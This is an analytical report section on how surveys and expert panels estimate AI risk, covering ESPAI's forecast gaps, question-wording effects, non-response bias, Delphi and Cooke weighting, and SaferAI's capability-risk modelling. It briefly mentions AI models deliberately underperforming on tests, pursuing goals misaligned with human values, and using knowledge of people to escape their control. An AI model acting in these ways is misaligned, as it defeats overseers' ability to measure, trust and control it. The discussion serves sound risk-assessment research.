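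### All tasks or all jobs

ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is about tasks. The survey asks a smaller group about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the forecast dates for the two should be close together.

| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
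|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which adds that the survey's authors still could not say why the gap is so large.

One explanation Grace and colleagues suggest for the 2023 gap is that only the HLMI group had to assume science would continue without major disruption, so the other group may have expected a disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. The median probability was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for full automation within 50 years. For disruption alone to account for the difference, respondents would have to think it at least 80% likely, since a 50% chance of HLMI in the remaining 20% of cases gives 10%.

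The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computing and mathematics, roughly their own field. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group the same job questions first.

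Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although the question told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". That instruction is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment, and a researcher hurrying through the survey could read the question the same way.

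The blogger thezvi suspects in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents chose not to think very hard about what a world with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be like. Taken literally, their answers imply that machines will be able to do everything better than people about two generations before they can do every job.

A third calculation supports the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate, so it doesn't show that HLMI will arrive by the forecast date, but it suggests that the HLMI answers fit the respondents' own experience better than the full automation answers do.

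Readers mostly see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation. He recommends combining the two questions, which on his method gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He accepts that purists might instead call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". That description is more informative than a combined date for anyone deciding how far to trust these experts.

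### Naming a cause of extinction

Answers to the three versions of ESPAI's extinction question differed less. In 2023, the mean was 3.2 percentage points higher for the version about human inability to control AI than for the version about AI advances in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because it is 2.7 times the standard error of about 1.2 points (from standard deviations of 26 and 23 points, with 661 and 1,321 respondents). Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

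One median was double the other, so the effect looks much larger in the medians than in the means. A journalist who quoted the version with the higher median could report that researchers think AI is twice as dangerous. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the general version lowered the mean by 1.8 points, but that is only about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Changing the question's format had a larger effect. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, they gave the "extremely bad" category a mean of only 9%. One might have expected a figure above the general version's 16.2%, because this category is at least as broad as extinction and respondents were assuming that HLMI would exist. People may assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign some to good and neutral ones. The medians don't show this difference either, since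 both are 5%.

Some changes in wording have little effect. Half of the sample saw an extra example about bias in the question on safety research, and it made almost no difference to their answers.

### Percentages or odds

All of ESPAI's extinction estimates are percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that asking for a percentage can greatly affect the answer. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes FRI's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) estimated the risk of various disasters. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, or 1 in 50.

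In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities written as odds, such as the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for the chance of extinction. The median answer for AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the group's earlier answer of 1 in 50.

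FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Someone who has just read about lightning deaths may choose a number of similar size. Percentages may instead push answers up, because most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, and 0.001% looks odd as an answer. One reader of FRI's announcement proposed separating the two causes by giving some people percentages with very unlikely examples and others odds with everyday examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

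Nobody knows whether AI researchers would react the same way. An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought specialists and superforecasters were less susceptible, specialists because most had already formed an opinion and superforecasters because they are more used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect this large could shrink a lot and still matter. If specialists' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, the median among the tournament's AI experts would drop from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

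Grace and colleagues think their respondents' training in quantitative work may protect them from wording effects. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, although one might expect practice with rare events to lower them. This is weak evidence, since people may think about AI risk because they already believe it is high. It would be easy to test this directly by giving the odds version to a few hundred respondents in the next round of ESPAI.

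### Predicting a vote

FRI later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since June 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. No single measurement could show which scenario had come true, so FRI asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and FRI at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

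Critics objected in November 2025 that the closest scenario may still be a poor match, so panellists could choose the rapid scenario in a world without any new cancer cures. They also objected that a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election.

Suppose one expert is sure that progress by 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel will call them rapid, and expects nobody to choose that label otherwise. Both could answer 23%, the first as a firm prediction and the second as an average over two possible futures. The second expert could also answer 0%, the share she thinks most likely. FRI's first description would have been fair only if most experts reasoned like her and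 also reported the average. FRI accepted the criticism and revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

### Words that respondents have to define for themselves

Respondents can answer the same question differently because they interpret its words differently. One reader of CaML's second round of polls on alignment wanted to take part but did not know how to answer. He thought "post-AGI" could mean a time that had already begun or one that would never come, depending on the definition of AGI. He wasn't sure whether an animal moving away from something harmful counts as suffering. For the statement that benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) will become useless, he wanted to know which benchmarks, how many and how useless. He said such details could move his answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

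CaML explained in footnotes that the statement mainly concerned tests of safety and alignment, and that "useless" meant people should stop treating the results as evidence of how models behave outside the tests. Even with these definitions, people could interpret the statement differently. Suppose two people both expect nineteen in twenty such tests to become useless. One agrees with the statement because nearly all will, and the other disagrees because some will not. The poll would record a disagreement even though they expect the same thing.

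CaML also asked people to treat their percentage of agreement as their confidence that a statement was true. Someone who was 95% sure one use of money was very slightly better than another should therefore give a higher percentage than someone who was 60% sure it was vastly better. People who skipped the instruction would probably give the higher percentage when they thought the difference was vast.

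Another respondent said they had changed an answer "quite a lot" after a comment explained what the organisers had meant. The written explanations under the polls help because they show how at least some people read each statement. The first reader recommended defining every statement as precisely as a public forecasting site would require, but conceded that fewer people would then take part. A CaML organiser agreed that greater precision could make the polls less accessible.

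### What would carry over to value understanding

None of these experiments varied the wording of a question about how well an AI must understand human values before it is safe. Any claim about which effects would reappear with such a question is therefore an inference, though some effects are much more likely to reappear than others.

Undefined words would almost certainly affect answers to a survey about what capability safe AI needs. "Understand" could mean predicting what one bakery owner wants or knowing the unwritten rules of a whole society, and "safe" could mean anything from a low rate of serious mistakes to no chance of an AI takeover. Respondents who interpret these words differently would seem to disagree about AI, even if they held the same views.

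Estimates of the capability safe AI needs would probably depend on which quantity the question fixes. A survey could describe an AI that judges 99% of difficult cases as a sensible adult would and ask how likely it is to be safe, or it could ask what rate of agreement would make an AI 90% likely to be safe. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), people who were given a year and asked for a probability predicted slower progress than people who were given a probability and asked for a year. If the same pattern holds here, people who are given the rate of agreement will state lower probabilities of safety, and the minimum capability will look higher. The direction is a guess, because respondents are used to thinking in years and have no comparable unit for understanding.

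The gap between people's answers about tasks and about jobs suggests that they would set a higher minimum capability for "working as a business assistant" than for the individual decisions that make up that work, especially if they had just imagined the hardest decision. Naming a specific danger, such as an AI that misreads its instructions, might also slightly raise their estimates of risk.

Whether a question asks for percentages or odds should matter little for everyday errors, since a tolerance of 5% is easy to express either way. It could matter a great deal for catastrophic misunderstandings, where people may want a limit of one in a million but be inclined to write 1% when asked for a percentage.

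LEAP's problem would arise only if a survey asked respondents to predict a later verdict. Researchers may be tempted to do this because there is no agreed way to measure when an AI understands people well enough. The survey would then measure what experts expect other experts to accept, and AE Studio's respondents appeared to judge that poorly.

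## Who is invited and who replies

Only some people receive a survey, and only some of those answer. The list of people the researchers try to reach is the sampling frame, and the share of them who reply is the response rate. If those who reply think differently from those who don't, the results have non-response bias.

ESPAI surveys researchers who recently published at certain AI venues and whose email addresses AI Impacts can find. Through 2022 the venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and since 2023 there have been six. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the added venues explain little of the change in opinions since 2022.

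For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents, the number in its title for the results. If such mistakes were equally common among people who didn't reply, the response rate among those it meant to invite was also about 10%.

ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, so some of the rise in risk estimates since then could come from a change in who replies. AI Impacts defends the 2023 rate by citing a review of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. ESPAI's rate is therefore normal for a survey of its size, but its results could still be biased.

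### What a 10% response rate leaves open

In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or lasting disempowerment. Call these researchers "worried". If r is the response rate and p is the worried share of respondents, the worried share of everyone invited must lie between two limits:

Lowest possible share = r × p

Highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The lower limit assumes that nobody who didn't reply is worried, and the upper limit assumes that all of them are. With r = 0.10 and p = 0.51, the limits are about 5% and 95%. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow the gap between them, which is always 1 − r. The usual margin of error, about 2.5 percentage points either way for 1,489 answers, accounts for chance in sampling but not for non-response.

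The extremes are very unlikely. The true share could be 5% only if every worried researcher replied and just one in 19 of the others did. A smaller difference in reply rates is more plausible. If worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as the rest, and p is their share of the replies, their true share is p / (p + k(1 − p)).

| Worried researchers' chance of replying, compared with the rest | Worried share of everyone invited |
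|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, about 15% of them and 7.5% of the others would have replied, which doesn't sound absurd. Even then, a third of the field would be worried. The median is more sensitive to who replies. If worried researchers were only 5% more likely to reply, they would make up just under half of everyone invited, and the median for that whole group would be below the published 10%.

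### What narrows the range

AI Impacts tries to get replies from people who have no particular interest in the subject. In 2023 it announced the survey beforehand, wrote to each researcher individually, offered $50 and sent many reminders. Reminders seem to raise the response rate a lot. In 2022, 8% to 9% of people replied to trial batches of invitations, compared with about 17% after several reminders.

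The invitation also gives little detail about the subject. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Some recipients might still recognise the organisers, so in 2022 AI Impacts varied the affiliations and logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford. It saw no systematic difference in response rates, though it concedes this was not a careful experiment.

People could still open the survey, dislike the questions and leave. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it answered nothing. Suppose that all 492 left because they thought the risk was tiny. Counting them would reduce the worried share on the general extinction question from 47% to 40%. The real effect was probably much smaller, since people could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first came up on the third. Once people had started, 95% of them finished.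 (In 2022 only 73% did, so there was more room for this kind of bias in that round.)

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied and compared them with those who had. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. One of the two notable exceptions was women, who replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate has little effect on the results. If their average estimate of the risk were ten percentage points below men's, correcting for this would lower the overall average by about a third of a point.

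People who took their first degree in Asia were the other exception, replying at 84% of the overall rate. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher median probabilities of catastrophe, so their lower response rate makes the published results look slightly less alarming than they should.

Comparisons like these can't rule out bias by opinion, because AI Impacts can look up where non-respondents studied but not what they think about extinction. If a third of researchers were worried in every country and at every level of seniority and citation count, and the worried were always twice as likely to reply, the respondents would match the people invited on all those traits, yet about half of them would be worried.

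In 2023, respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median extinction estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Committed safety researchers therefore can't be the reason the median is that high. Even if all of the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in these impacts were worried, excluding them would only reduce the worried share from 47% to about 41%.

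This still leaves people who have barely thought about AI risk but react strongly to being asked about it. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Twelve used it, and two of them gave as one reason that they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as drawing attention away from present problems to long-term risks. AI Impacts says this tiny poll could mean that objectors make up something like 10% of non-respondents, but it thinks that unlikely and expects that the effect on the results would be small even then. With a response rate of 10%, there would then be nearly as many objectors as respondents. If no objectors were worried and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the worried share would be 46% instead of 51%. Twelve people are far too few to show whether objectors make up 10% of non-respondents.

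AI Impacts suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would be a better test. If the extra people who reply for more money are less worried, those who still don't reply are probably less worried too.

These checks make a true share near 5% or 95% very implausible, but they don't rule out 40% or 60%. Most of the checks also come from the 2023 round, when the response rate was 1.5 times as high.

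### The critics' case

Some of the researchers quoted in Scientific American's article on the 2023 survey were invited to take it but didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, didn't take part because she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to be heard.

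Dietterich declined for a reason related to his opinion about AI risk, and refusals of that kind bias the result directly. Mitchell's reason seems unrelated to opinions about AI risk, but refusals like it can still bias the result indirectly if busy, senior people think differently about AI.

Critics can end up in the sample too. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the scenarios didn't make clear how capable the imagined AI was or when it would exist. This is also a problem for anyone using ESPAI to learn what capability safe AI needs, and a higher response rate would not fix it.

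AI Impacts replies that the survey is less focused on extinction than critics think. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. AI Impacts answers that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

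Mitchell also objects that ESPAI's sampling frame leaves out FAccT and AIES, two leading AI ethics conferences. Including them would hardly change the totals. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues, including four of the six that ESPAI samples. Three ethics venues, FAccT and AIES among them, published 2.5% of the papers, while machine-learning venues published 76.5%. If ESPAI added ethics researchers in that proportion and none of them were worried, the worried share would fall from 51% to a little over 49%.

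Inviting a few ethicists to a survey that gives every author one vote makes poor use of what they know, because their answers will barely change the average. Someone who has spent years studying how automated decisions harm people may have more to contribute on how well an AI must understand a society's rules than hundreds of people who design faster training methods.

Some critics prefer the University College London survey, in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Karanam uses it to counter media hype and reports that malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were among the more common answers. According to AI Impacts, that survey had a response rate of 4% and excluded about a fifth of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs the rival ESPAI survey, so it isn't a neutral judge. But if the 4% is right, the share of all invited researchers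 who would give existential risk as their main worry could in the worst case be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered. Someone who dismisses ESPAI because of its response rate can't consistently rely on this survey instead.

### People who no longer publish

Researchers at frontier companies are harder to replace in a survey than conference ethicists, because nobody outside those companies has seen the same systems. Portfolio reports that ESPAI describes these researchers as probably under-represented in its 2024 sample, since their companies publish less and less at the six venues. The survey may therefore invite someone with a single conference paper but not someone who tests an unreleased model every day.

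Their absence probably affects the answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities. If that holds more widely, ESPAI underestimates how many researchers expect very fast progress, and that expectation is one reason for wanting a lower capability ceiling. The sample is too small and selective to show how large the effect is. Concern about automating AI research was not confined to one group, since 20 of the 25 named it as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

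Company researchers know the most about current models but also have more to lose, so inviting more of them would add both knowledge and conflicts of interest. Many own shares in the firms that sell the models, and some took the job because they believed that careful people ought to build the technology first.

The sampling frame also leaves out people who never went into AI or gave it up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who thinks current methods are a dead end is less likely to spend a career on them, and someone who thinks they are too dangerous may quit. Optimism about AI's potential could raise or lower estimates of danger, since people who expect little from AI have little reason to fear it.

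### Polls without a response rate

Despite its gaps, ESPAI has a known list of invitations, which an open forum poll lacks. CaML collected the community votes for its second round of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum and advertised the polls on LessWrong and to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knows how many people saw the polls without voting, so there is no response rate, and the worst-case limits are 0% and 100%.

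People could also choose which statements to vote on. Only 73 voted on whether work to prevent s-risks was on track, compared with an average of about 96 per statement. Someone who was unsure might have skipped a statement or picked the middle of the scale, and CaML says it can't tell the difference. The percentages on a disputed technical question could therefore come mostly from people who felt confident enough to vote.

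All 14 researchers on CaML's panel answered, but CaML had picked them. They included people from Animal Ethics and other groups concerned with suffering, as well as engineers from Nvidia and Amazon. CaML cautions that the forum voters, like the panel, may care more about animals and s-risks than the wider alignment community does, though it says some answers suggested that the voters had diverse interests. For future polls, it would prefer a separate form that draws equally on several online communities, which would broaden the sample, although respondents would still select themselves.

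Self-selection may also help explain why the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk gave much higher estimates than ESPAI's respondents. However, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the audience's version of the question included a bracketed "unimpeded" condition that ESPAI's did not.

### Whether a representative sample is the right aim

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, one participant doubted that such a broad group were all experts. Another replied that the survey was meant to reach machine-learning researchers and never implied that they had special expertise about risk.

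How much non-response matters depends on what one wants to know. AI Impacts says that one purpose of the survey is to test the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Non-response hardly matters for that, because about 760 published researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2024, which contradicts the claim whatever the other 18,000 think. It matters much more to a government that wants to know whether the profession would support a rule, because that requires a representative sample.

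Most respondents could be wrong about how capable a safe AI must be. Averaging many guesses cancels errors only when the errors point in different directions. If most respondents have never studied a question and have all picked up the same impression from the news, a representative sample will measure that impression precisely, whether or not it is correct. In 2023 only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and nobody asked whether they had thought about how capable it must be to be safe.

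Asking only people who have studied the question would select for worry, since many of them studied it because they were already worried. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust experts when there is a consensus, and that there is none here. He gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. With experts this divided, the result of asking a few of them depends largely on which ones are chosen.

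One could instead pay a random sample of researchers to study the arguments for a capability floor and a ceiling. At ESPAI's rate of $50 for about a quarter of an hour, or $200 an hour, 100 researchers could study for two eight-hour days for $320,000, roughly three times what AI Impacts mentions spending on payments to respondents. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would answer before studying and the other half afterwards, so a difference between the halves would show how studying changes opinions. However, far fewer people would agree to two days than to a quarter of an hour, and those who did might already be unusually interested.

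## Expert panels that estimate risk at stated levels of capability

Finding a floor or a ceiling requires risk estimates at several levels of capability under the same safeguards, but ESPAI covers only one level. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists put such questions to panels whose members get briefing papers, time to think and a chance to learn why others disagree. Panels avoid some of the faults of a questionnaire completed within 15 minutes, though they can't make up for missing evidence.

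### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing, then writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for high and low ones. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers stop changing much. Because nobody knows who wrote what, a junior member can contradict a famous one, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

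*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds of a Delphi panel typically take three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took years. Agreement at the end is also weaker evidence than it looks, since experts may move towards the majority because they are tired of defending an unusual view.

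IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a variant in which the experts talk to each other. They first estimate alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then privately make a second estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates, and the experts don't have to reach agreement. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this four-part format because it reduces overconfidence.

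Experts will state different levels of confidence, so the organisers usually stretch or shrink everyone's range to a common level, such as 90%:

Adjusted lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90 / confidence

Adjusted highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90 / confidence

Suppose an expert's best guess is 90 accidents a year, and the expert is 70% confident that the true number is between 30 and 300. The adjusted range is about 13 to 360.

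Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by their accuracy on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, over 20 questions the truth should fall below the lowest value about once, between the lowest and middle values about nine times, between the middle and highest values about nine times, and above the highest value about once.

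| | Below lowest | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful expert | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Overconfident expert | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would stray at least this far from the ideal by chance. To find it, the organisers calculate

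D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each column and p is the ideal share. They then look up D in a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). The overconfident expert's ranges missed the truth ten times when they should have missed it twice, which gives a D of about 20 and a tiny score.

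An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rises as the ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a set minimum gets no weight. If the two experts in the table were equally informative, the careful one would count about 7,000 times as much as the other. One or two experts can therefore supply almost the whole answer, which is sensible if skill on the test questions carries over to the real question.

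It is a big assumption that panelists who forecast accurately can also judge what capability safe AI needs. Organisers could ask them to predict how often particular AI models will fail unpublished tests of moral judgement, but someone who predicts those results well may know little about whether an AI that passes the tests is safe.

### Benchmark tasks as levels of capability

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has built a method for estimating how risk changes with capability. Murray and colleagues start with a concrete scenario, such as criminals attacking companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They split the yearly damage into the number of groups that try, the number of attempts each group makes, the chance that an attempt completes every necessary step, and the damage each successful attempt causes. They first estimate each factor for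 a world without AI, using past incidents where they can, and then ask how AI would change it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt has to pass three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% succeed, or 40 a year. If each success causes $500,000 in losses, the total is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of passing the third step from 10% to 30% and changes nothing else, annual losses triple to $60 million.

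Murray and colleagues describe an AI's capability by the benchmark tasks it can solve. They rank the tasks in a benchmark by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, they ask experts to imagine a language model that solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Joining the answers gives a curve of risk against capability. A regulator could use the curve to find the hardest task a model could be allowed to solve before the expected damage passes an accepted limit. That task would set a capability ceiling under stated safeguards.

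The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, so a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who estimate small steps separately may be imagining different attacks. If one has a phishing email in mind and another a bribed employee, their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Taking every value in a run from the same expert helps with this problem. Fewer, larger steps would avoid it, but they are harder to estimate and show less about where AI makes a difference.

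A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Murray and colleagues also ran a small check on whether such people can recognize false estimates. They sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates with reasons, three of which they had falsified, and he disputed all three. The check involved only one expert, but few surveys of AI researchers include any test of this kind.

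The method would be harder to apply to value understanding. It requires tasks that can be ranked in a single order of difficulty, but an AI might grasp the unwritten rules of an office and still misjudge what a grieving customer wants to hear. It also requires a benchmark on which the best models score well below the maximum, because otherwise the tasks can't distinguish between models.

Murray and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that their estimates assume test results reflect what a model can do. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on the tests will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty. They believe their method can be extended to loss of control over AI, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

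### Why cyber risk is easier to judge than biological risk

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used SaferAI's approach to look for minimum safety standards that would apply to all frontier companies. (They call these standards "floors", but the standards limit dangerous capability, so this report calls them ceilings.) They built a model for cyber risk, but concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a number.

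The difference is in what people have been able to observe. Many cyberattacks happen every year, and victims report some of them. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that total damage worldwide is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is wide, but it makes much smaller or larger totals unlikely. Researchers can also run AI agents on a simulated company network and count how many of the 32 steps of an attack they complete.

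Biological attacks are rare, so there is little data for estimating their risk. The absence of recent attacks does set an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues note, but the limit is loose. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 20 years, its annual probability could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of 20 years without an attack (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Murray and colleagues add that fewer people are likely to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity.

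A cybersecurity expert can therefore start from a known rate and estimate how AI would change it, while a biologist has to reason out most of the answer. The cyber estimates may still be inaccurate. The attack volumes and success rates in Anterola and colleagues' cyber model are illustrative guesses, which they hope to replace with IDEA estimates and better data.

Value understanding involves both kinds of risk. Ordinary misunderstandings, such as an assistant cancelling the wrong contract, are common enough that experts could count them and learn from the results. The risk that an AI understands people well and uses that knowledge to escape their control is more like the biological case. It may be even harder to estimate, because there is no record of the same harm occurring without AI to start from.

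### What 272 experts expected from misaligned AI

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the Delphi study behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 24 risks. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. In the later rounds, experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. The organisers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which made them easy to leave unchanged.

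For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which organisations and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

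One of the 24 risks was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, and 125 experts claimed expertise in it. Their average probability of catastrophe was 9% with pragmatic mitigations, 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual, which implies a business-as-usual figure of about 17%. These figures aren't comparable with ESPAI's, because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than human extinction. When all 272 experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, misaligned goals were not among the five most common.

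The list also included "lack of capability or robustness", meaning AI that fails because it isn't good enough. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from this risk was between 5% and 10%. The panel therefore took seriously both harm from incompetent AI and harm from competent but misdirected AI, and gave them fairly similar chances of causing catastrophe. The categories overlap, however, because a separate risk called "dangerous capabilities", put at 12% with mitigations, also covers harm from misaligned systems.

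The study can't show where a floor or ceiling for capability lies, because it varied the safeguards without specifying how capable the AI was. Two experts who gave probabilities for the same item had very different systems in mind. One expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and that misalignment in such models could go unnoticed until it caused a catastrophe. The other expected many narrower systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, and therefore many smaller harms.

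The safeguards were also vague, because the organisers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They can't say whether the 8-point drop reflects confidence in those policies or only that a high starting figure has more room to fall. Even after three rounds, experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Misalignment was among the subjects with more disagreement, which the organisers attribute to the lack of any historical rate. Discussion can't supply that rate, though it can clear up misunderstandings about a question.

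### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Good panels are slow, and few people are qualified to sit on them, so some researchers have tried using language models as panellists. Lorenz and Fritz instruct a model to answer as five experts with different backgrounds, while another copy acts as facilitator and circulates an anonymous summary.

Most questions about risk have no known answer, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the models on three cybersecurity benchmarks, where predictions could be checked. They hid one AI system's result at a time and asked the panel to predict it from the others. Panels made from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and the benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise. The models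 were relying on what they had learned about particular named systems, which they can't do for an AI that hasn't been built yet.

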